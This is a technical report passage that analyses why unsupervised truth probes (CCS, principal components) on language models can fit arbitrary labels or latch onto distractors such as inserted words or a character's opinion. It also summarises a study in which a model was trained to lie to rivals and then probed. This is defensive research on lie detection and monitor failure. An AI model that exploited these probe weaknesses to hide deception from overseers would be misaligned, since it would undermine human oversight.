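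Beyond that point the fraction of labellings that the probe can fit begins to fall, and it reaches exactly one half at N = 2(d + 1). Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per adjustable weight. According to Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, activations have 1,024 entries in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J, which were two of the models in the original CCS experiments. Cover's formula gives:

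| Model | Entries | Fits every labelling of | Fits half the labellings of |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 1,024 | 1,025 statements | 2,050 statements |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 4,097 statements | 8,194 statements |

The share of labellings that a linear probe can fit drops abruptly around the halfway point. In 1,024 dimensions, a probe can fit all but about two in a million labellings of 1,850 statements, but only about one in 80,000 labellings of 2,250 statements.

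Truth probes are typically trained on far fewer statements than this limit. Six hundred statements have about 4 × 10^180 possible labellings, and a linear probe on UnifiedQA could fit any of them if the activations are in general position. If many activations nearly coincide, some labellings will require enormous weights. The previous section gave a statistical reason for using small families of probes when labels are scarce, but the linear family is not small when there are a few hundred labels and each activation has thousands of entries.

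A linear probe can fit the answers to several hundred sums without being able to do arithmetic, so it may be unable to classify a new sum correctly.

### What regularisation and held-out data cure

Cover also called a new point ambiguous if some planes that perfectly separate the labelled points put it on one side and others put it on the other. The labellings that leave the new point ambiguous are exactly those that double in the counting proof, so if every labelling the probe can fit is equally likely, the chance of ambiguity is C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d). For a fifth point in the plane, it is 8/14.

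A new statement is ambiguous if one probe that fits all the training labels classifies it as true and another classifies it as false. With 600 training statements in 1,024 dimensions, the chance of this is 1, whatever the training labels were. In high dimensions, the chance stays close to 1 until there are about two training statements per dimension, then falls to roughly 1/(r − 1) for r statements per dimension. Even with four statements per dimension, about a third of new statements would be ambiguous.

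Real probes do much better because true and false statements tend to form clusters, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between them. Training is therefore more likely to produce some of the probes that fit the data than others. Cover deliberately left the clustering and the training method out of his calculation.

Regularisation strengthens that preference by penalising large weights. Suppose one feature moves activations by ±5 along its direction and another moves them by only ±0.1. To answer with a probability of 0.9, the probe needs θ·φ(x) + b to be about 2.2, which takes a weight of 0.44 on the first feature or 22 on the second. A penalty on squared weights is 2,500 times larger for the second feature. This discourages memorising, because arbitrary labellings usually depend on small differences between activations, but it equally discourages reading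 a faintly represented belief. It also favours any prominent feature, whatever it means. The result depends on how the experimenter scales the activations, too. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of problems in the original code, warns that normalising the variance matters a lot with even the slightest regularisation.

Testing on new statements is a better safeguard against memorising. If the labels are coin flips, a probe may get 100% on the training set, but it will get about 50% on new statements. Nearly all of the 4 × 10^180 labellings fail this test, because the model represents nothing that would extend them to new cases. The labellings that pass follow features the model represents, such as truth, topic or what most people think. If a feature other than truth matches the truth labels in both the training and the test data, we can't determine from the held-out score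 whether the probe tracks that feature or truth.

### Every yes/no feature satisfies the CCS loss

CCS trains a probe without labels, so the probe has none to memorise. The probe only has to give confident and opposite outputs on the two halves of each contrast pair, and Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy this requirement. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that count against this expectation.

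Theorem 1 says that, for any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and predicts h. The function can be anything, for example whether the question has an even number of letters. To prove it, let the probe output

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because one of the two numbers is always zero. The final prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

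A probe that ends in a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it can only approach this ideal. Theorem 2 removes that restriction and applies to any probe p. If f is the set of yes/no answers that p gives, then for any other set of answers g, some probe gives the answers g and has exactly the same loss as p. The construction keeps p's outputs on every question where f and g agree. Where they disagree, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻.

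The consistency loss stays the same, because it equals (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² before the change and (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² after it. The prediction goes from ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] to one minus that value, so the answer flips (leaving aside exact ties at 0.5). The original confidence loss does change, however, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.05, and after the replacement it is 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetric version,

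min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

which is the same before and after because the replacement only reorders the four numbers.

The correction had a separate motivation, which was that a probe with the same output for every text gets its lowest original loss at 0.4, not 0.5. The theorem does not depend on the correction, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on the questions where f and g disagree also flips the answers and leaves both parts of the original loss unchanged.

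Together, the theorems show that a low CCS loss alone is no reason to think that a probe reads truth. Any such reason has to come from the kind of probe, the training procedure or the activations.

### Are these probes linear?

The probes in both proofs are arbitrary functions from texts to numbers, whereas CCS searches only among linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their theorems do not show that the probes "are expressible in the probe's function space", or that training would find them.

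Suppose one coordinate of the square is h and the other is the answer word. The probe in Theorem 1 must output 1 for "Yes" when h = 1 and for "No" when h = 0, and 0 in the other two cases. This is one of the two labellings that a line cannot separate. If activations held only h and the answer word, as two separate coordinates, no linear probe could produce those outputs.

Farquhar and colleagues nonetheless place the burden of proof on those who expect CCS to find knowledge. They think no robust argument ensures that the choice of model, prompt or optimiser will lead a linear probe to knowledge rather than something else. This is a fair reply to the claim that the loss picks out truth, but it doesn't establish how many arbitrary labellings are excluded by restricting probes to linear maps.

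Some linear algebra gives most of the answer for the training data. The derivation below is original to this report, not taken from Farquhar and colleagues.

For n contrast pairs, let aᵢ and cᵢ be the centred activations of the "Yes" and "No" halves of pair i. Centring makes the aᵢ sum to zero, and the cᵢ as well. If these are the only two linear dependencies among the 2n vectors, the vectors span 2n − 2 dimensions, which requires 2n − 2 ≤ d.

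Under this assumption, we can choose the n values θ·aᵢ freely as long as they add up to zero, and likewise the values θ·cᵢ, and some θ will produce all of them. Now pick any labelling in which k questions get "Yes" and the other n − k get "No", with at least one question in each class. Set b = 0 and choose

θ·aᵢ = 1/k for the "Yes" questions and −1/(n − k) for the "No" questions,

θ·cᵢ = −θ·aᵢ.

Both lists add up to zero, as required. We then multiply θ by a large number M. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two outputs for each pair add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. As M grows, every output approaches 0 or 1, and the confidence loss approaches zero. With four questions, one labelled "Yes", the values of θ·aᵢ before scaling are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓, and M = 15 brings the average loss down to about 0.00003.

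Under these conditions, a linear probe can bring the training loss as close to zero as we like for any labelling that uses both classes. It cannot do this for the two labellings that give every question the same answer. A probe that answers "Yes" to every question would need θ·aᵢ + b to be positive for every i. Because the centred aᵢ sum to zero, adding these inequalities shows that b must be positive. The probe would also need θ·cᵢ + b to be negative for every i, which makes b negative by the same argument. Centring therefore excludes probes that depend only on the final word, as intended, but it excludes no other labelling of the training set.

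### The training sets of 2022

Burns and colleagues trained on 600 of 1,000 examples from each dataset, except COPA, which has only 500 examples and gave 300 for training. They wrote each question with 8 to 13 prompts, about nine on average, and centred the activations separately for each prompt. With nine prompts, 600 questions give 5,400 pairs and 18 centring constraints, so the required dimension becomes 2 × 5,400 − 18 = 10,782.

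| Training set | Dimensions required | UnifiedQA (1,024) | GPT-J (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, one prompt | 598 | enough | enough |
| 600 questions, one prompt | 1,198 | too few | enough |
| 600 questions, nine prompts | 10,782 | too few | too few |

The original code made the constraints slightly weaker than the table assumes. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* reports that the code centred the activations before splitting them into training and test sets. The training activations therefore don't add up to exactly zero, so a linear probe can fit even the one-class labellings if the model has at least 2n dimensions.

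Where the table has "too few", the proof no longer guarantees a fit, but one may still exist. With 600 questions and one prompt, UnifiedQA is only 174 dimensions short. The final answer to a question depends only on whether p⁺ is larger than p⁻, and so on whether θ·(aᵢ − cᵢ) is positive. If the 600 differences have no linear dependency besides the one from centring, they need only 599 dimensions, so a linear probe on UnifiedQA can still produce any two-class labelling as its answers. The proof doesn't guarantee a loss near zero, but such a loss is still likely for most labellings if the activations resemble points scattered symmetrically around zero. Cover's limit is then about twice as many vectors as each vector has entries, or about 2,048, and there are 1,200 vectors here.

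Using nine prompts constrains the probe, because it produces 10,800 vectors, more than twice the number of entries in each vector even for GPT-J. Burns and colleagues trained on all prompts by default, so the derivation does not show that their main probes could have fitted any set of answers. But how much the extra prompts constrain a probe depends on how differently the model represents them, and the differences may be small because a feature of the question has the same value in all nine wordings. If the nine centred activations for a question were almost identical, fitting one would nearly fit the other eight, and the required dimension would fall back to about 1,198.

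One experiment by Burns and colleagues falls well within the range where the proof applies. They trained CCS with a single prompt on 1, 2, 4 or more pairs to see how much data it needs, and it often did well with very few. Sometimes a single pair was enough, although results varied a great deal between datasets. Truth may be easy to find in the activations, as they concluded, but the loss can't explain why CCS found it. With eight pairs in general position, linear probes can reach a loss near zero for at least 254 of the 256 possible labellings. With one pair, almost any direction will do, provided that the two halves differ along it. CCS must have reached a useful direction because of the shape of the activations and the way training moves through them. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is a weighted sum of the training activations, so it tends to be largest along directions where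 the activations are large, although the optimiser they used rescales each entry of the gradient before taking a step.

### Fitting the pairs and finding a feature

Theorem 1 is about all questions, but the derivation covers only those in the training set. Suppose h is a coin flip for each question. With 600 pairs from GPT-J and one prompt, a linear probe can reproduce all 600 flips with almost no loss. On new questions, it will match the flip half the time, because its output depends on how the new activation happens to overlap with the old ones.

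A probe can generalize to new questions only if the model's activations for those questions contain a direction that separates "h is 1 and the answer is Yes" and "h is 0 and the answer is No" from the other two combinations. This direction is the third dimension that the square was missing. Truth is a natural candidate, because whether an answer is true depends on both the question and the answer word. Whether models also have such a direction for unrelated features is an empirical question.

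A low loss on new pairs, which can be measured without labels, is therefore much better evidence than a low loss on training pairs. It shows that the probe detects something that flips consistently between the two halves of a pair, though that something may not be truth.

Roger tested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On new pairs, CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. They often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Burns and colleagues had published a histogram of confident, well-separated answers from UnifiedQA on COPA, but those answers came from the training data. When Roger also plotted the test data, many answers fell near 0.5.

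Accuracy held up anyway, because the final prediction averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and can be correct even when one of them is badly wrong. With p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.9, the loss is about 1.6, eight times that of the constant guess, yet the prediction is 0.545 and counts as "Yes". Roger concludes that CCS succeeds because it finds a part of activation space that is informative about the answer, and that the direction it finds is not especially truth-like. Without weight decay, a common form of regularisation, the test loss became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat.

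There is better evidence that CCS does more than memorise. Burns and colleagues trained it on each dataset and tested it on the others, where it usually did about as well as a probe trained on the test dataset's own questions. Training on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly above the 71.2% without transfer. An arbitrary labelling of 600 reviews could not have transferred this well. Roger likewise found that one CCS probe trained on all datasets lost little accuracy compared with a separate probe for each. However, high accuracy partly depends on the dataset. Roger also tested untrained probes with random weights, choosing the better of the two possible assignments of "true" and "false", as Burns and colleagues had done. These probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

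### Twenty probes with nearly the same accuracy

Roger tested whether a model has only a few truth-like features by running CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. One hope behind CCS was that there would be few enough for a researcher to list them and then pick out the belief with a little extra evidence. Over 20 rounds, with probes trained on all datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

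Combinations of these directions often work well too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are about a million combinations, and Roger infers that identifying the right one would take at least 20 bits of further evidence. Choosing a single direction from the 20 would take only about 4.3 bits.

However, twenty perpendicular probes can all detect the same feature. Suppose a model stores one feature, with value +1 or −1, in each of 20 entries of its activation vector, with a little independent noise in each. A probe on any one of these entries detects the feature almost perfectly, and probes on different entries are perpendicular. Roger's next experiment seems to support this explanation. Removing the single direction between the average true and false activations reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%.

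But that experiment also can't show whether the 20 probes all read the same feature or read several features that predict the same labels on these datasets. A commenter on Roger's post built artificial data with two independent dimensions that each predicted the label, and removing the difference between the class means again left no accurate linear classifier. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires questions for which the candidate features predict different labels.

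Roger also ran CCS from ten random starting points on a single dataset and compared the resulting directions. Where the probes were accurate, CCS found roughly the same direction each time, even though many others would have worked almost as well. He regards a cosine similarity of 0.4 as large in spaces of this size. Two unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

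## What does a linear probe find when another feature is more prominent than truth?

Roger's CCS runs kept returning to roughly the same direction, and the fit to the data does not explain why. A plausible explanation is that the feature along this direction moves the activations a long way. If two features explain the training data equally well, the usual ways of training a linear probe lead to the one that moves the activations further.

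### Why small weights favour large features

Suppose an activation has just two entries, αt and βs. Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 or −1 depending on a distractor, such as whether most people agree with the statement. The positive numbers α and β are the distances by which the two features move the activation. A linear probe with weights θ₁ and θ₂ (and b = 0) computes the score

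θ₁αt + θ₂βs.

Now suppose that t and s agree on every training item. The score becomes t(θ₁α + θ₂β), so any weights with θ₁α + θ₂β = 1 separate the true items from the false ones equally well. The weights (1/α, 0) read only truth, and (0, 1/β) read only the distractor. The choice with the smallest squared weights is a mixture:

θ = (α, β) / (α² + β²)

This is because a set of weights of a given length produces the largest score when it points along (α, β). On a new item where the two features disagree, s = −t and the score is

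t(α² − β²) / (α² + β²).

If β is larger than α, the score has the wrong sign. With α = 1 and β = 3, the score is −0.8t, so a probe with perfect training accuracy classifies every such true statement as false.

The same thing happens without any penalty on the weights. At each step, gradient descent adds some multiple of each training activation times its label. Here that product is always (α, β), so weights that start at zero stay on the line through the origin and (α, β). The difference of class means also lies on this line. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that linear neural networks still prefer certain features when the margin between the classes is controlled, so the preference for small weights is not the only cause.

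A few training items on which truth and the distractor disagree may not be enough to make a probe read truth. One is enough in the two-entry model, because the smallest-norm probe that gets it right with the same margin as the other items reads truth alone. But real activations have thousands of entries, and a probe can use the spare ones to memorise the exceptions. Suppose truth is ±0.1 and the distractor is ±5, as in the regularisation example in the last section, and the two disagree on five of several hundred training items. Suppose also that each item has one extra entry, of size 1, that is zero for all the others. Reading truth alone takes a weight of 10, so the squared norm is 100. Reading the distractor takes a weight of 0.2, and correcting the five exceptions takes a weight of 2 on each of their extra entries, so the squared norm is 0.04 + 5 × 4 = 20.04. The smallest-norm probe mixes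 the two strategies, but it gets about five sixths of its score on ordinary items from the distractor, so it is wrong on new items where the distractor and truth disagree.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that logistic regression trained by gradient descent can rely more on a large shortcut than on a feature that predicts the labels perfectly, even when there are more training items than weights. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found experimentally that trained models could rely more on a feature that was four times as large than on one that predicted the label more reliably. This bias was stronger in models with nonlinear units, so keeping a probe linear may reduce the problem without removing it.

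In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) deliberately built a training set in which the truth always matches the answer the task prescribes. The task gives a model a secret bit in its prompt, which it should report correctly to an ally and reversed to a rival, so the true bit and the prescribed answer match on every ally prompt. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, and fitted a labelled linear probe for the true bit on ally prompts only. On rival prompts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations.

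The second probe also had about twice as many examples. Since the prompt states the bit, that probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief. The ally-only probe got the rivals right in earlier layers. Jayabahu did not measure the sizes of the two features, but we would expect this pattern if the answer the model is about to give grows more prominent towards the output.

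### Without labels, the features need not agree

A labelled probe goes wrong only to the extent that the distractor goes along with truth. Let r be the correlation between t and s in the training data, with each of them balanced. The class means then give a direction proportional to (α, rβ), and items where the features disagree get a score proportional to

t(α² − rβ²).

When r = 1, this is the earlier case. If a coin flip decides s, r is close to zero and the distractor mostly drops out. Some of its effect remains because, in 600 items, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.04 in either direction. That is enough to make a probe based on the class means misclassify items if the distractor is more than about five times as large as truth. Logistic regression is less exposed to this, since misclassified training items would raise its loss.

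Taking the top principal component offers no such protection. It picks out the larger feature even when the two are uncorrelated, as in the example of Alice in the first section.

Schouten and Bloem (2025) found in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the accuracy of CCS depends more on its confidence loss than on its consistency loss, even though looking for consistency was supposed to make CCS different. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with 30 random starting points each, on five datasets where the full method scores between 87 and 100%. Accuracy fell to between 60 and 70% with the consistency loss alone, but stayed between 81 and 100% with the confidence loss alone.

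Burns and colleagues had added the confidence loss only to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution in other ways, and the consistency loss still did badly by itself. Their explanation is that a confident output needs θ·φ(x) to be far from zero, which, for a θ of fixed length, favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component. So the confidence loss biases CCS towards prominent features.

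### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues had already shown the consequences of this in 2023. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and they took activations from layer 30 of 80. They fitted CCS, the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the differences between the halves of each pair into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and one prompt wording per dataset, and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

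In the first experiment, Chinchilla read film reviews, each followed by a statement that the sentiment was positive or negative. For a random half of the reviews, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of both halves of the contrast pair, and for the rest they added "Shed". All three methods had classified the sentiment well before. Now they were at 50%. The principal component and k-means sorted the reviews by their last word instead, and so did a substantial share of the CCS runs, with 100% accuracy. (Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so it is puzzling that a linear probe can detect it while giving the halves opposite outputs. The next section explains how.)

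What the probes found depended on which feature was more prominent. On DBpedia, a set of texts to be sorted by topic, the correct answer lay along the first principal component and the banana/shed distinction along the second. The principal component and k-means found the correct answer, while CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the banana/shed distinction. This is useful evidence that prominence affects what a probe finds, because plots of the activations show which feature is more prominent independently of the probes' accuracy.

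The second experiment used an opinion, because real reviews don't end in "Shed". The prompt describes Alice as an expert and includes the words "they always copy her answers". The review is followed by Alice's verdict, which is positive or negative at random, and then by a question about what "you" think. All three methods predicted Alice's verdict and failed to predict the review's sentiment, and this time CCS did so in nearly every run. A single mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result, and the choice of layer made little difference.

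The probes may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, which would directly show that a probe can track what a character believes, but two other features would give the same result. Each text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once from Alice and once at the end, and Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probe may only detect whether the two words match. It may also detect how expected the last word is, since the prompt has just told the model that everyone copies Alice, which makes an ending that agrees with her less surprising. The probe fails to detect sentiment under all three explanations, but it tracks an opinion only under the first.

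The third experiment removed the repeated word. Alice sorts DBpedia texts by topic, and the prompt includes three worked examples. In the modified version, she answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt does not include her answer to the final text. Half of the final texts were about companies, and on these, nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted Alice's wrong answer. Accuracy on other topics remained fairly high. The principal component and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic, although plots showed that Alice's opinion had also split the activations into separate clusters.

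Word matching can't explain this result. But the contrast pairs in this experiment end with a report of which choice "Alice says". If Alice is bound to answer wrongly, a report that she gave the wrong answer is accurate, so a probe that tracks her answers might be tracking the truth of the whole sentence. The experiment shows that two people could disagree about what the probe should output, and that chance determines which of those outputs CCS produces.

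Results were more mixed for the two smaller models, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. T5-11B was one of the original CCS models, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained to follow instructions. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

| Distractor | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Found on film reviews and BoolQ; all unsupervised methods near chance on DBpedia | Mostly resisted, though some CCS runs found the word |
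| Alice's stated opinion | Found after one mention | Found after several mentions |
| Alice's dislike of companies | About 60% accuracy on other topics; the probes had probably learned to detect companies | Correct topic found throughout |

In a subtler version, Farquhar and colleagues wrote statements that implied a political stance and its typical mistakes, hoping to find that CCS reported the beliefs that go with the stance. The probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy, and the researchers could not tell whether the idea was wrong, Chinchilla was too weak or the code had a bug. The evidence that these methods detect a character's beliefs, and not just words in the prompt, therefore comes mainly from the anti-capitalist experiment on one model.

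### Changing the prompt without adding a distractor

Farquhar and colleagues compared three natural prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt only asked whether an answer was true or false. The second gave instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for the principal component and k-means. The other models showed no such clear pattern, and T5-11B was mostly at chance.

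They argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the methods were detecting knowledge. I put less weight on this experiment than on the others, because a warning about myths may help the model work out which answers are myths. In that case, a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would also become more accurate. Jang and colleagues found that even the position in the prompt changes how well a linear readout works. The instruction experiment still shows that a researcher has to choose a prompt and, without labels, has no principled way to choose it.

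A few months earlier, Emmons had attributed most of CCS's performance to the contrast pairs, because simpler methods reached 97 to 98% of CCS's accuracy in the 2022 results.

Farquhar and colleagues checked this by counting how often CCS and the top principal component gave the same answer. Two unrelated methods with accuracies of 80% and 85% would agree on 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of questions. In every case they tried, the two methods agreed more often than this calculation predicts from their actual accuracies.

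Some of the agreement comes from the algebra. Write a and c for the values of θ·φ(x) on the two centred halves of a pair. The principal component maximises

Var(a − c) = Var(a) + Var(c) − 2 Cov(a, c).

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, as the confidence loss requires, and the last term increases the total when the values have opposite signs, as the consistency loss requires. Schouten and Bloem, who credit Belrose and colleagues with this decomposition, also found cases where the two methods gave different results. They took Llama-2-7B's activations at the full stop of statements about which country a city is in. CCS scored 98%, but the top principal component scored 51% because truth lay along the second component. The results were similar for product reviews, where CCS scored 93% and the top component 53%.

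So the consistency loss can reject a direction along which the two halves vary widely and independently of each other, but it can't reject agreement with Alice, because that flips between the halves exactly as truth does.

### The same kind of probe with labels

Logistic regression draws a flat boundary through the activations, as do all of the methods that failed here. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on the same data with the correct labels and report that it worked well in all their experiments. On DBpedia with the random words, it solved the task for T5-11B, where the unsupervised methods were near chance. Truth was therefore linearly represented, but nothing in the other methods favored it over other features.

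Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they report logistic regression's accuracy on the training data. They also joined the activations of the two halves, which doubles the number of weights. As the last section showed, a linear probe with that many weights can fit a few hundred labels of any kind. The formula above gives a better argument. Farquhar and colleagues assigned their random words and Alice's stated opinions at random, so r was close to zero, and training on labels should cancel such distractors whatever their size. Jayabahu did score the labelled probes on held-out prompts, and the one whose training data separated truth from the prescribed answer made no ranking errors.

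In the anti-capitalist experiment, the labels also determine what counts as success. If the activations represent what Alice would say, as the clusters suggest, a researcher who labelled each text that way could train an equally accurate linear probe to predict her answers.

### Distractors that nobody inserted

Unlike the banana, some distractors are already present in real datasets. Schouten and Bloem found one in COPA, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS usually does no better than guessing on this dataset. They replaced it with a method that ranks directions by how strongly the two halves of a pair contrast along them. The top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, because the two choices often differ in pleasantness as well as correctness. Choosing answers by the second direction was correct 70% of the time, compared with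 68% for the best CCS run.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. It used Llama 3.1 8B and included both methods without labels and easy-to-hard training. The easy questions were labelled number comparisons from Marks and Tegmark. For comparison, the paper also tested methods that prompt the model without reading its activations. One of these, bootstrapped prompting, gives the model a few examples labelled with its own earlier answers and repeats this several times.

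In the first set of tests, the model sees a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and must judge whether the first solution is more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues added a cue to one of the two solutions at random:

| Cue | Change to the problem | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's answer agrees with one solution | Loss of more than 10 percentage points |
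| Punctuation | One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

They think sycophancy did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three cues to the model. That is plausible, but they inferred each cue's salience from the damage it did. Measuring how far each cue moves the activations would make the explanation testable. The professor's answer may also be a special case because, in ordinary text, it is some evidence about which solution is right, whereas an exclamation mark is not.

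Two other datasets already contained competing features. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. This was also true with a prompt about whether the statement was correct, except for methods that combined many principal components. The other dataset contains comments from a news site, and the prompts were about either toxicity or sexual explicitness. Even with the explicitness prompt, the answers of all methods except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

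These results are harder to dismiss than the banana result, because a real user might well ask a model to check political claims. However, the prompting methods mostly failed too, so the probes don't fully explain the failure. Whether a politician's claim is correct often depends on obscure facts, and a model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned many of them. If so, it would contain little information about the truth of these claims for any probe to find. Political leaning is much easier than truth to tell from a claim's wording.

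Variance in the hard questions can't explain why easy-to-hard training fails, because the probe isn't trained on them. One possible explanation is that the truth and distractor directions overlap. Suppose the easy labels give exactly the right truth direction, but the distractor's direction has a cosine similarity of c with it. The score on a hard question is then αt + cβs. With c = 0.2, the distractor outweighs truth in the score if it is more than five times as large. The distractor could be absent from the easy questions, in which case accuracy on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

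### Combining many directions

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and the ordinary labelled loss on the easy ones. The hard questions are meant to supply the candidates, and the easy labels are meant to rule out the wrong ones.

The other remedy is an ensemble that adds up the scores of 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the leading principal components. In the version without labels, each new probe counts positively if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the questions, and negatively otherwise. Because this is a vote, it will favour a distractor if most of the probes partly detect it. The version with labels weights each probe in proportion to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), using its AUROC on the easy questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times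 as much as one at chance.

Only the ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR, and they did not avoid toxicity on the news comments. The remedies sometimes helped, but none helped reliably. Canavan and colleagues also tried to remove the advantage of large features by rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that their scores all had the same variance. This reduced accuracy on the sycophancy problems, probably because most low-variance directions contain little except noise, which the rescaling amplifies. Normalising the activations within clusters, a method designed for this problem, did not help appreciably either.

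Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues also encountered prominent features by accident in some of their other tests. In one, the methods had to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. Accuracy was low even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples in the training set. The researchers attribute this partly to features such as the length of the text. Another test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions, but CCS learned to distinguish the mathematics from the politics.

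When every solution in the training set was wrong, CCS and the top principal component did as well as with a balanced training set, or better, even though centring should have removed truth from the activations, because all the texts ending in "Yes" were false and all those ending in "No" were true. The methods may have detected the model's own estimate of whether each solution was correct, which still varies among wrong solutions. That would suggest they can find beliefs, but it doesn't explain why they did significantly worse when every training solution was correct.

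Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and that some of their datasets are unrealistic. They add that in real use these failures would go unnoticed, because people would turn to such methods where they have no labels to check against. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, and the tests with deliberately competing features all used the same 8-billion-parameter model. Model size could matter. When all or almost all of the command sequences in the training set were safe, the probe trained on number comparisons detected malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version.

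## Can a linear probe read combinations of unrelated features?

In many runs of the banana experiment, CCS sorted the reviews by whether Farquhar and colleagues had added "Banana" or "Shed", which its loss seems to rule out. CCS looks for a probe that gives opposite outputs on the two halves of a contrast pair, but both halves ended with the same word. A probe that outputs 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed" therefore has a loss of 2 on every "Banana" pair and 1 on every "Shed" pair, far above the 0.2 that a constant guess can achieve.

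Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, raised this objection when the results came out, and Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, answered it. The probe reads the exclusive-or of "Banana" and "the appended answer is negative", which is true when exactly one of the two holds. On a "Banana" pair it outputs 1 for the positive half and 0 for the negative half, and on a "Shed" pair it does the reverse. The loss is zero, and the final prediction is 1 for every "Banana" pair and 0 for every "Shed" pair, so the probe sorts the reviews by their last word.

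A small example shows why centring doesn't prevent this. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and the second is +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The third is the product of the first two, which is +1 exactly when the exclusive-or is true.

| End of the text | Activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
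| negative, Banana | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| positive, Shed | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| negative, Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

If half of the reviews get each word, the "positive" texts average (0, 1, 0) and the "negative" texts average (0, −1, 0). Subtracting these averages sets the second entry to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The first entry is the same for both texts in a pair, so CCS can get opposite outputs only from the third. The top principal component and k-means use the difference between the two texts, in which the first entry is 0 and the third is +2 or −2.

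Truth follows the same pattern, with "good review" in place of "Banana" in the table. A text that calls a review positive is correct if the review is good, and a text that calls it negative is correct if the review is bad. Truth in a contrast pair therefore also combines a feature of the question with the appended answer, and CCS works only if centring leaves such combinations intact. Shah saw no way to fix the problem with more centring without also breaking the intended use. Someone who knew about the inserted word could remove the banana combination and keep truth by centring the four kinds of text separately, but they would have to label the distractor first.

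### City statements from Alice and Bob

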